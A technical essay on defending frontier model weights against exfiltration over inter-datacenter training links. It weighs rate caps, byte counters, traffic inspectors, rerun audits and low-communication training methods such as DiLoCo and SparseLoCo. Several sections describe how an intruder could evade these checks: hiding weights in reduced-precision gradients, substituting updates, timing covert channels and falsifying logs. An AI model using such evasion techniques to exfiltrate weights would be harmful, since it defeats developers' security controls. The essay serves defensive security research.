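Real links make the thief's job even easier because they have so much spare capacity between bursts. On the 400-terabit link in the earlier example, a thief could send an extra copy in the gap between two exchanges without displacing any training traffic. To force any displacement, the developer would have to cap the link close to its average rate. That can double the length of each step for as long as the cap is in place, while the theft might slow training only slightly and temporarily.

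Some thefts don't crowd out training traffic, even on a full link. Tapping the fiber only copies traffic that is already there. An intruder who controls the software at one site could also send the gradients slightly less precisely and use the freed space for the weights. Dropping one bit from each 16-bit number would free a sixteenth of the traffic, enough to carry a full copy of the weights in 16 steps, or under three minutes. The volume and timing would look normal, and the only trace would be some extra rounding error in the updates. With text served to customers, readers might at least notice something odd.

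### When the warning comes too late

A warning protects the weights only if someone can act on it before the copy is complete. When the outgoing data is text, even the crudest theft takes a day or more, which leaves time to investigate and disconnect the servers. On the synchronization link, a thief who uses the full capacity for one step can copy the weights in ten seconds. An engineer would see a stalled step, which could also be a brief network fault, and the copy would be complete before anyone could work out which it was.

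The value of a warning also depends on when the theft happens. If weights are stolen a third of the way through a run, the thief has an unfinished model, and a warning still helps after the copy has left because the developer can find the intruder before the better version exists. A thief who waits until the last day of training gets a nearly finished model, and a warning then can protect only the next model. The thief doesn't need to be on the link for long, since one copy is enough.

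A late warning may still help if the thief has to move the data again over a slower connection. Data diverted to a compromised machine inside one of the sites would have to leave through that site's other capped connections, which might take weeks. Data diverted from a router or cable outside the sites faces no such delay, unless the developer controls and limits the network there too. Two terabytes also fits on a single storage drive, which a thief could carry out of a site without using the network.

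People are too slow to stop the fastest thefts, but an automatic device might be fast enough. Synchronous training is regular enough that the developer can calculate in advance how many bytes each step should send. A simple counter at the edge of the site could cut the link as soon as a step exceeded that number. This is the most promising form of the reply because it limits unexplained traffic instead of the overall rate.

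The budget would have to be very tight. If the counter allowed 1% extra for things like resent data, a thief could use that 1% to copy the model in 17 minutes. Making the theft take 30 days would require keeping the excess below about 8 megabytes in each 2-terabyte step, or four parts in a million. Checkpoints, restarts and changes to the training software would need separate allowances, and each checkpoint is six times the size of the model. A false alarm would stop a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips.

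Even a perfect byte counter would detect only extra data. An intruder could send less precise gradients to make room for the weights, or replace one step's gradients with the weights, without changing the number of bytes sent. To detect either, the developer would have to inspect the contents of the traffic.

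## Can anyone inspect what a synchronization link carries?

A thief could replace genuine updates with stolen data of the same size. To catch this, a developer needs an inspector that can keep up with the link, read the traffic unencrypted, and recognize a genuine update. The first two are engineering problems that a developer can probably solve by spending money. Recognizing a genuine update is harder because the numbers contain no mark of being genuine. The most promising approach is to rerun a sample of the training and check whether it produces the same numbers.

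### Keeping up with the link

The most detailed design for such an inspector comes from research on how countries could verify an agreement about AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would overwrite the parts of each packet's header where data could hide, and record a hash of the rest. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes, and it can't be used to reconstruct the data.

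The device is designed for models that serve customers, and the design assumes cables that carry 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have already built devices that rewrite packet headers at that speed. Google processes internet traffic on ordinary servers that can each handle 37 gigabits per second.

The trillion-weight run in the earlier example averages 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, enough to occupy 16 of the faster devices or 44 of the servers. But the traffic comes in bursts, and to pass them without delay, the developer would need enough devices for the link's full capacity. That would take 4,000 of the faster devices for a 400-terabit link and up to 480,000 for the largest links that Meta describes. These devices also do fairly simple work, and a statistical test on every number would take more computing per packet.

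A developer could use fewer processors by storing each burst in memory and inspecting it more slowly. But if 16 devices held back each update until they had inspected it, every training step would take twice as long. An optical splitter could instead send a copy of the light to the inspector while the original went straight through. This wouldn't slow training, but the inspector could only raise an alarm, not block anything.

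### Getting inside the encryption

An encrypted update looks like random noise, so inspection has to happen where the data is unencrypted. Cankaya and colleagues put their inspector just inside the data center, between the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to the chips. The inspector is an excellent target there because everything that crosses the link passes through it in readable form, and some software setups send updated weights as well as gradients.

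Under the draft SL5 standard, an inspector at the edge of the site could not read the traffic unless the developer provided the keys. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt data only internally and encrypt it again before even their host computer can reach it, so that a compromised host cannot expose the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise names encryption between chips as an obstacle to network taps.

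One way around this is to record the traffic and decrypt it later. Where a data center encrypts its internal traffic end to end, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the device hash the encrypted data while the operator stores the keys and the originals. An auditor could later ask for both. The device would never hold keys or readable data, so an attacker who broke into it would gain little. In the trillion-weight example, however, the originals would take 17 petabytes of storage a day in each direction, so a developer would probably keep them only briefly.

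An inspector that reads the traffic is easier to contain than the site it monitors, because it has very little to send out. If 4,000 devices each produced one 32-byte hash per exchange, together they would send about 1.1 gigabytes a day. Sending a 2-terabyte model at that rate would take five years, so an egress cap works well on the inspector's output. Cankaya and colleagues would also put a splitter on the line that carries the hashes, so the operator can confirm that the line carries nothing else.

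### Telling gradients from weights

Software that screens a chatbot's answers for stolen data can assume that the answers are meant to be readable by people. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes two such filters. One searches for odd patterns such as long runs of digits. The other uses a language model to flag messages that are much less predictable than usual. A careful thief can evade both, but only by producing plausible sentences.

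Gradients and weights are both long lists of numbers, but they differ statistically. For example, gradients vary a lot from one training step to the next, while weights change very little. A test for such patterns might catch a thief who sent an undisguised copy of the weights. But anyone who controls the software that produces the updates can hide other data in numbers that look ordinary.

A simple ban on sending weights wouldn't work either, because some systems have to send them. In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, sites train separately and exchange updates through a central coordinator. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that each site sends the coordinator pieces of its current weights, which the coordinator uses to calculate the update. A site that has been offline for too long also gets a complete copy of the weights and optimizer state from another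 site, and that transfer differs from a theft only in its destination.

Filters that only look at the data also have a theoretical limit. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theorem that holds under a standard assumption in cryptography. For any test that a computer can run in reasonable time, some method of hiding data (possibly a very slow one) sets off the test hardly more often than honest traffic does. A related result helps the defender, because a hidden message can pass as honest traffic only if it contains no more information than there is randomness in that traffic, so a thief couldn't hide anything if an inspector knew exactly which numbers an honest site would send.

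### What simpler checks can catch

Without knowing what the numbers should be, an inspector can still check that traffic follows the format of its protocol and look for unexpected volumes or types of traffic. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests both checks in the catalog of security controls that the draft SL5 standard builds on. Thiergart and colleagues treat such checks as additions to a hard cap. A cap does little on a synchronization link, so protection there would have to rely more on these checks.

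Training traffic is regular, which makes inspection easier. According to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), when one machine in a training cluster falls behind, its sending rate fluctuates, while every healthy machine sends either at full speed or not at all. NVIDIA uses this pattern to find slow machines inside a cluster. The same measurements might reveal a machine that is sending extra data, although traffic between sites may be less regular.

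Decoupled DiLoCo's schedule is even more specific. In Google's experiments, the software divided the model into 24 pieces, mostly similar in size, and each site sent one piece at every step in a fixed rotation. An inspector could know in advance which piece was due and how many bytes it should contain. Inspection is weakest when traffic departs from this schedule, as when a returning site receives about three times the model's size in data over at most 24 steps. An intruder who could pose as a returning site would get the whole model through the normal procedure, so the inspector would also have to verify the identity of the site requesting it.

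| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Data beyond the budget for a step | Stolen data that takes the place of genuine data |
| Timing | Transfers between exchanges, unexplained delays | Anything sent during a normal burst |
| Destination | Traffic addressed to an unapproved machine | A tap on the fiber, or a compromised machine at an approved address |
| Format | Ordinary files, commands and malformed messages | False numbers in a correctly formatted update |
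| Size and schedule of each exchange | Missing, repeated or oversized pieces, unplanned checkpoints | A false piece of the right size, sent on time |

The timing and order of packets can themselves carry a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that on a 100-gigabit cable, varying the number of packets could convey up to 19 bits every ten milliseconds. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take about 270 years to send over one cable, or 24 days over 4,000 cables in parallel. Changing the order of packets could convey much more. They propose releasing a fixed number of packets in a fixed order on a fixed schedule. This should be easier on a training link, which carries nearly the same traffic at every step, than on one that carries customer requests.

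A false update would pass all these checks if it had the right size and format, left on time, and went to the right place. To detect it, the inspector has to know what the numbers should have been.

### Rerunning a chatbot's answers

Rinberg and colleagues tested this idea on models that serve customers. They assume that an attacker controls the server running the model and hides the weights in its answers. A secure log records every prompt, answer and random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. A second, isolated server regenerates a random sample of the answers and checks them against the log for differences.

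This works because the chatbot's software uses the seed to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Given the same prompt and seed, the second server should pick the same token. In about 2% of cases it might not, because tiny rounding differences between two runs can change a close choice. The second server therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each token with that seed, and flags the unlikely ones. It also checks how highly the model ranked each token, which further narrows a thief's options.

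The team tried this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position they counted how many tokens the checker would have accepted, which gives an upper limit on the information a thief could hide by any method. For the largest model, the limit was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked thief could send. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract and as 0.01% in its list of results.

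Checking takes little compute. A model normally writes one token at a time, but the checker already has the finished answer and can process it in a single pass, which uses the chips roughly three to five times as efficiently. It also needs few samples. If 1% of messages contain stolen data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. This works only if the attacker cannot alter the log, choose the seeds, predict which answers the second server will check, or take over that server.

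The method also delays theft for less time when traffic is heavier. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% to about a tenth of a bit per token. They calculate that an attacker who controlled every answer from a cluster of 200,000 chips, all generating tokens at full speed, could still leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### What carries over to training

Training is in one respect easier to check than a chatbot's answers. Generating an answer involves random choices at every token, but a gradient has exactly one correct value, down to the last bit, once the starting weights, the batch, the seeds and the order of the arithmetic are fixed.

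The order of addition matters because computers round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips that split up a long sum in different ways therefore get slightly different gradients.

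An auditor can't ignore such differences, because a synchronization link carries too much data. If 0.5% of the traffic went unchecked, as in the chatbot study, a thief could send a full copy of the weights in 200 steps, or 33 minutes in the trillion-weight example. As with a byte counter, to make the theft take 30 days, the auditor could leave no more than four parts in a million unchecked, so in practice the rerun has to match exactly.

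Reruns also take more computing, relative to the original work, than in the chatbot study. Training already processes whole texts in one pass, so rerunning 1% of the steps takes 1% of the run's computing. Checking only some of the numbers in a gradient saves little, because most of them can't be calculated without running the whole batch through most of the model.

Recomputation also takes too much compute to check every update before it is used. That would require a second set of chips repeating all of site A's work in parallel, and if the developer had those chips at site B, it wouldn't need updates from site A at all. Recomputation is therefore useful only for auditing a sample of past exchanges.

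### Making a training run repeatable

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) showed that an auditor could reproduce training exactly on a different type of chip. The trainer and the auditor both calculated with more digits than they needed and then rounded. The trainer also recorded which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor could do the same. This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. If the two results differ, the auditor can compare hashes of the weights at successive points in training to find where the difference began.

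Their method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal training, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A cryptographic proof of correct training, which requires no rerun, took 22 minutes per step on a small image model, while their method took six seconds. The rounding record leaves a dishonest trainer some freedom, but only about 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step made any difference. They left training on many chips at once to future work.

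*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete pretraining run in which anyone can rerun any step and get the same bits, even on a different maker's processor, but its central calculations ran several times slower than they would with standard software. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports results for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. On models with 7 to 14 billion weights, its replays matched all 2,100 tested steps exactly, and each step took only about 9 to 13% longer. A developer auditing its own runs could use the same type of chip for training and replay, so it wouldn't need results that match across makers.

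Repeatable software also slows models in use less than it once did. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one company's first version, in September 2025, reduced the chips' output by about 61.5%. Another team soon cut this loss to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that a large production model can run this way with little loss of speed.

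Training at several sites adds another source of variation. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the coordinator combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for every site, so a slow network or a broken chip changes the result. To make a run repeatable, each part of the system logs at every step which messages it has received, how many tokens it has processed, and any failures and recoveries. During a replay, the software follows this log instead of reacting to new events, so the replay matches the original bit for bit, regardless of what the network and chips do the second time.

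Google built this feature to find bugs and study failures, not to detect theft, but the log is close to what an auditor would need. With the log, the training data, a site's starting state and the pieces it received from the coordinator, an auditor could replay that site without rerunning the others. Google's main experiments involved models of up to 9 billion weights and on the order of a thousand chips.

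The main difficulty is that an attacker who controls a site could falsify its log. False entries about delays or failures would probably hide little, because they offer few choices compared with billions of numbers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator faking hardware failures in a 200,000-chip serving cluster could leak only about a thousand bits a day. False records of the starting weights or the data are more dangerous, so the developer would have to record hashes of both on equipment that the site's own staff and software can't change.

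### The cost and odds of sampling

If the developer of the trillion-weight model accepts a 10% slowdown to make its run repeatable, in line with *ReplayAudit*, and reruns a random 1% of the steps, it needs about 11% more computing. Only about a tenth of that increase comes from the reruns, and the rest comes from making the run repeatable. If repeatable software made the whole run several times slower, as it did the core calculations in *OPEN-1B*, hardly any frontier developer would accept the slowdown.

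The chance of catching a thief depends on how many steps the theft affects. If an auditor reruns a fraction s of the steps, chosen independently at random, and the thief tampers with n of them, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Share of each update the thief replaces | Steps needed for a full copy | Chance of detection if the auditor reruns 1% of steps | If the auditor reruns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
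| All of it | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling works best against slow thefts, which are the hardest to notice in other ways. A thief who replaces an entire update will probably escape the sample but is likely to be noticed by other means. If site A sends stolen data instead of a gradient, site B applies a meaningless update, and either the model suddenly gets worse or the two sites' copies stop matching. Comparing a hash of both copies after every step would reveal a mismatch with almost no overhead. An intruder who controlled both sites could avoid these signs, leaving sampling as the only check.

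The auditor also needs the weights as they stood just before each sampled step. Saving them at every step would take as much space as recording all of the site's outgoing updates. *OPEN-1B* keeps a checkpoint every 100 steps, which takes far less space, but the auditor would then have to rerun whole stretches of 100 steps. A theft lasting 100 steps in a row would fall within one or two stretches, so sampling 1% of the stretches would catch it only 1 or 2% of the time, not 63%.

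A better arrangement would keep the weights from the last few steps in the memory of the site's computers. A 2-terabyte copy spread over several thousand machines takes up less than a gigabyte on each. Decoupled DiLoCo already copies the model into the host computers' memory after every step, for other reasons. The auditor would choose which step to check only after the site had sent its update for that step, because choosing earlier could warn an intruder to behave.

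An audit cluster could have just 1% as many chips as the training run, because the software can repeat the larger cluster's additions one after another in the same order, as *OPEN-1B* does even on a single device. But it would be busy around the clock, and its results would still come late, since rerunning a ten-second step would take about 17 minutes. A thief who took 1% of each update could finish a full copy in that time, so the audit would mainly protect later versions of the model.

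### Who would run the audit?

Proposals for verifying AI agreements face a harder version of this problem, because the company or country operating the data center is the party being checked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Inspectors would then rerun the declared programs to check whether they account for the recorded data. Taps on individual chips would be very difficult to install, while taps farther from the chips would be easier to install but reveal less. The reruns would also require a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

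A developer that audits its own link avoids most of this, since it already owns the weights, the data and the chips. But random sampling works better for the treaty inspectors than for a developer trying to catch a thief. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing it. A large secret project would leave many false records, but a thief needs only one false exchange. In the example run of 864,000 steps, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.4% chance of finding it.

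Nobody has yet demonstrated the full system on a link between training sites. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months, and they are preparing a separate design for taps on the networks between chips. The audit cluster would also hold another full copy of the weights, so the developer would have to guard it as closely as the training sites. Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting their checking server send out only its verdicts, and the same limit would work for an audit cluster.

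## How do low-communication methods reduce the traffic, and by how much?

Rate caps and content inspection are both hard to apply to a link that carries an update as large as the model at every step. A developer can reduce this traffic by changing the training method so that the sites exchange updates less often, send smaller updates, or both. Published methods cut total traffic by a factor of between 24 and about 2,200 compared with ordinary training. But some don't reduce the peak rate, and a cap has to be high enough to allow the peak.

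Most of these methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated averaging, which other researchers had developed to train a model on many phones without collecting their owners' data.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo divides training into rounds. Every site starts a round with the same weights, and the round then has four stages.

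1. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. It updates its weights with an ordinary rule, the inner optimizer. DiLoCo uses AdamW, the most common choice for language models.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it had at the start of the round. The result is its outer gradient.
3. The sites average their outer gradients, for example with an all-reduce.
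4. Every site goes back to the weights from the start of the round and uses the average to update them. This is the outer step, and the rule for it is the outer optimizer.

The simplest outer step subtracts the average outer gradient from the starting weights, which leaves every site with the average of all the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and that a rule called Nesterov momentum worked best. It keeps a running total of past outer gradients, so a weight that has moved in one direction for several rounds tends to keep moving that way. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the rule out as two formulas, where Δ is the average outer gradient and m is the running total:

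m = β × previous m + Δ

new weights = starting weights − α × (Δ + β × m)

In the original DiLoCo, α is 0.7 and β is 0.9. The table shows how one weight changes over two rounds at two sites, with m starting at zero.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weight at the start | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Site A's weight after H steps | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| Site B's weight after H steps | 0.480 | 0.447 |
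| Outer gradients of A and B | 0.060 and 0.020 | 0.020 and 0 |
| Average, Δ | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Running total, m | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Δ + 0.9 × m | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| Shared weight at the end | 0.447 | 0.411 |

In round 1, plain averaging would have moved the weight to 0.46, and momentum moves it slightly further. In round 2, the two sites lower the weight by only 0.01 on average, but the shared weight falls by 0.036 because m still contains most of the change from round 1.

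Only the outer gradients have to cross the link. Each site stores its own AdamW state, and each can compute m locally because all the sites receive the same averaged outer gradients.

With H set to 1 and simple gradient descent in both optimizers, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. At the other extreme, the sites would train separately for the whole run and average their weights once at the end. Douillard and colleagues tried values of H from 50 to 2,000 on a model with 150 million weights and chose 500 to balance communication against quality. In their main experiment, eight groups of chips each trained for 64,000 steps and exchanged outer gradients 128 times, compared with the 64,000 exchanges that ordinary training would have needed.

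### Why the total falls but the peak does not

An outer gradient has one number for each weight, so it is as large as an ordinary gradient. The formula for ring all-reduce traffic therefore needs only one change. With K sites and a gradient of size G,

average data sent by each site per step = 2 × (K − 1)/K × G/H

In the trillion-weight example, with two sites and ten-second steps, setting H to 500 means each site sends 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds, or about every 83 minutes. That is about 35 terabytes a day instead of 17,000. The average rate falls from 1.6 terabits per second to 3.2 gigabits per second.

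But each time the sites sync, they still send the whole 2 terabytes at once, and in plain DiLoCo they stop training until the exchange is over.

A fixed cap applies every second, including during the burst. If the developer capped the link at the average rate of 3.2 gigabits per second, each exchange would take 5,000 seconds, and the chips would spend as long waiting as computing. To keep the wait to 5% of the computing time, the developer would have to allow 64 gigabits per second, 20 times the average. The link would then be idle for most of each round, and a thief could send about 20 copies of the model in that time. A daily quota of bytes would allow the bursts, but a thief could use up a large part of it in minutes.

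Volunteers trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used DiLoCo with H at 100 and 8-bit numbers. With about 14 participants, each round consisted of about 38 minutes of computing followed by 8.3 minutes of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing only about 82% of the time.

### Spreading the traffic out

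Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced peak traffic by splitting the model into fragments of a few layers each and sending each fragment on its own schedule. With H at 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites would exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same as in plain DiLoCo, but no exchange contains more than about half of the model.

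In most of the experiments a fragment had three layers, so a model with 24 layers had eight fragments and each burst was an eighth of the size. A deeper model has more fragments, so each burst is a smaller share of the whole.

The second change lets the sites keep training during an exchange. A site sends its outer gradient for one fragment, trains for a few more steps, and applies the shared update when it arrives. By then its own copy of the fragment has changed, so it blends the two versions, for example by averaging them. This gives the sites more time to send the same amount of data, so a slower link is enough. Douillard and colleagues allowed one step for the transfer in their main experiments. They recommend no more than five, because longer delays brought little further gain in a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights.

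The third change makes the updates smaller. The sites send each number in the outer gradient with 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its size, so only 16 different values are possible. The receiving site converts the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them up. Compared with 16-bit numbers, this gives a compression factor of 4, and the formula becomes

average data sent by each site per step = 2 × (K − 1)/K × G/(H × c)

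where c is the compression factor. Unlike a larger H, a larger c reduces the peak as well as the total, because every burst contains fewer bits.

The measured savings match this formula. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 25 billion tokens, with H at 100. Ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes, while their method exchanged 1.1 terabytes, about 400 times less. Exchanging updates less often cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using 4-bit numbers cut it by another factor of 4. Each burst was 32 times smaller than a full 16-bit update, because sending the update in fragments reduced the burst by a factor of 8 and the 4-bit numbers reduced it by a factor of 4.

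They also estimated that, over a link of 1 gigabit per second, this run would take 109 hours with ordinary training and 0.88 hours with their method. Either method would take 0.67 hours on an infinitely fast link.

In the trillion-weight example, suppose H is 100 and the developer divides the model into 25 equal fragments, so the sites exchange one every four steps. At 4 bits per weight, each fragment is 20 gigabytes. If each transfer can take the full 40 seconds before the next one begins, the link carries a steady 4 gigabits per second. Plain DiLoCo with H at 500 had almost the same average, but here the peak equals the average. The developer could therefore cap the link just above 4 gigabits per second without slowing the run, which would leave almost no idle time for a thief to use.

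Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. Douillard and colleagues simulated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights and calculated the bandwidth at which the chips would be computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, while their full method needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second at all three sizes. A larger model has more data to send, but its steps also take longer, which leaves more time to send it. The simulations limited only the bandwidth between data centers, and the largest model they trained had 4 billion weights.

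These methods need extra memory because each site has to store the weights from the last exchange and the running total m, which raises the requirement from three numbers per weight to five. With fragments, most of this extra data can stay in the host computers' ordinary memory, because the chips need only one fragment's worth at a time. For a model with 100 billion weights, the chips would need about 2% more memory.

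### Removing the need to wait

In Streaming DiLoCo, every site still has to take part in every exchange, so a failure at one can stop the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this dependence by having the central coordinator described earlier combine the updates. It splits the training among "learners", groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model and train independently. A site can host more than one learner.

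In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, every learner sends the coordinator, at each step, the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, collects from them the piece of the model that is due, and performs the outer step. It then sends the new version of that piece to all the learners, which keep training in the meantime and replace their own version when the new one arrives.

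In most of Google's experiments, the minimum was a single learner. The coordinator could wait a little longer for others if the schedule allowed. The system gives each exchange two training steps to finish, so the spare time is

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the minimum + time to exchange the piece)

If each step takes 10 seconds, reaching the minimum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 12 seconds, the coordinator has 7 seconds left to wait for late learners. A slower link would shorten that wait, so a tight rate cap could exclude some updates even if it never stopped the training.

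Each learner's influence on the average is proportional to the number of tokens it has processed since the last exchange, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that was offline for half of its steps gets half the normal influence. One that took every step but processed half as many tokens in each gets a quarter.

Google's experiments sent one of 24 pieces at every step, so each piece was sent once every 24 steps (H = 24). This cut total traffic by a factor of 24, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo, but spread the traffic more evenly over time. To balance the pieces, the software sorts the model's blocks of weights from largest to smallest and adds each one to the smallest piece so far. The largest piece is then at most a third larger than it would be under the best possible division of the same blocks.

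The exception is the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the models whose pieces Google compared, this table was a separate piece and significantly larger than the others, so a cap that fits the typical piece would delay it. Google also tried splitting individual blocks of weights, which made the pieces more equal in size. The resulting models were competitive, but Google chose the simpler scheme for its final experiments.

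Traffic also peaks when a learner recovers from a failure. If the returning learner receives its copy of the weights and optimizer state over 24 steps, traffic toward it rises to four times the normal level. A developer with a fixed cap would have to leave room for this peak or accept a slower recovery.

Each number sent can also use fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that 4-bit outer gradients worked about as well as 16-bit ones on a model with 2 billion weights, while 2-bit ones greatly reduced quality. Using 4 bits brings the total reduction in traffic to 96-fold.

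The coordinator is split into parts, one for each learner, and the 4-bit compression applies to the outer gradients these parts exchange with one another. If each part is at the same site as its learner, only these compressed gradients need to cross between sites during normal training. If the parts are elsewhere, the learners would have to send them pieces of the actual weights over the link.

### How fast a link does Decoupled DiLoCo need?

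Google used simulations to estimate the link speed needed to keep the chips computing 99% of the time while training a model with 5 billion weights. The table gives the results in gigabits per second.

| Setup | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 data centers, 1-second steps | 195 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 2 data centers, 5-second steps | 49 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
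| 8 data centers, 1-second steps | 391 | 3.8 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the required speed falls by a factor of 89 with 16-bit numbers and 368 with 4-bit numbers. This is a much larger reduction than in total traffic, because ordinary training sends its data in short bursts, while Decoupled DiLoCo has two full steps to complete each transfer. If the developer accepts chips that compute only 75% of the time, ordinary training needs 81 gigabits per second and the 16-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.2, which is lower by a factor of 68.

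The figures for Decoupled DiLoCo look slightly too low. At 16 bits per weight, one twenty-fourth of a 5-billion-weight model is 3.3 gigabits. A site that sends this much every second needs a link of at least 3.3 gigabits per second, not 2.2. The simulation may have let two overlapping transfers each use the full speed of the link. Even 3.3 gigabits per second would be 59 times lower than the speed required for ordinary training.

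Google also tested the method over real distances, training a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center, because each exchange fit within a single training step. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

This is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo can run over ordinary long-distance connections. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the team had not reserved extra bandwidth and called the comparison "somewhat contrived". Ordinary training lost little speed in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia. The 12-billion-weight test measured speed, not traffic, so the savings in gigabits are still based on calculation and simulation.

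### Sending only the largest changes

Even at 4 bits per weight, an update to a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes. SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi and colleagues, reduces this by having each site send only the largest values in its outer gradient, typically the top 1 to 12%, and treat the rest as zero.

Douillard and colleagues had earlier tried setting some of the values to zero in DiLoCo, and found that it hurt training much more than using fewer bits per value did. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that momentum causes this by repeatedly pushing the few weights whose changes the sites sent.

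SparseLoCo drops the shared momentum. Instead, each site keeps a buffer of everything it has not yet sent and adds to it in every round:

buffer = 0.95 × old buffer + outer gradient

message = the largest values in the buffer, rounded to 2 bits

new buffer = buffer − message

The sites then average their messages and subtract the result from the shared weights. A small change that recurs each round builds up in the buffer until it is large enough to send, so the buffer acts much like momentum.

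Suppose a site can send only one value out of four, and its first outer gradient is 0.05, −0.02, 0.01 and 0. It sends the 0.05 and keeps the rest in a buffer. In the next round, the outer gradient is 0.01, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. After the site adds these to 95% of what it kept, the buffer holds 0.01, −0.039, 0.0195 and 0.005. The second value is now the largest in magnitude, so the site sends it.

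The buffer also keeps what the rounding removes, which may be why SparseLoCo can use 2-bit numbers while Decoupled DiLoCo can't. Two bits allow only four values, so the sender includes a short table that gives the number each one stands for.

The receiver also needs to know which weights the values belong to. In a model with 72 billion weights, a position in the full list takes 37 bits, far more than the value. SparseLoCo therefore divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picks the largest values within each block, so a position within a block takes only 12 bits.

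Sarfi and colleagues compared several methods on a model with 512 million weights. Each total below is the size of one site's message multiplied by the number of exchanges. DeMo, an earlier method, compresses the update but exchanges it at every step.

| Method | Size of one message | Number of exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 16-bit | 1.02 gigabytes | 2,445 | 2,490 gigabytes |
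| DiLoCo, H = 15, 8-bit | 512 megabytes | 163 | 84 gigabytes |
| DeMo, sending 0.78% of values | 10 megabytes | 2,445 | 24 gigabytes |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, sending 3.12% of values | 17 megabytes | 163 | 2.8 gigabytes |

SparseLoCo sends about 890 times less than ordinary training because it combines fewer exchanges with smaller messages.

### What the 146-fold compression of Covenant-72B means

The largest run with SparseLoCo produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update over the internet, each using at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Lidin and colleagues report a compression of more than 146 times "relative to dense gradient communication", which means sending every value. They do not say how many bits each value would have had, but we can work this out from the run's settings.

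The participants sent 64 of the 4,096 values in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. Sending the whole block as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, so the compression factor is about 146. Relative to a 16-bit copy of the weights, the factor is about 73, because the block would take 65,536 bits at that precision.

Both figures are for a single exchange. The participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so they sent about 2,200 times (73 × 30) less data than if they had sent 16-bit gradients at every step.

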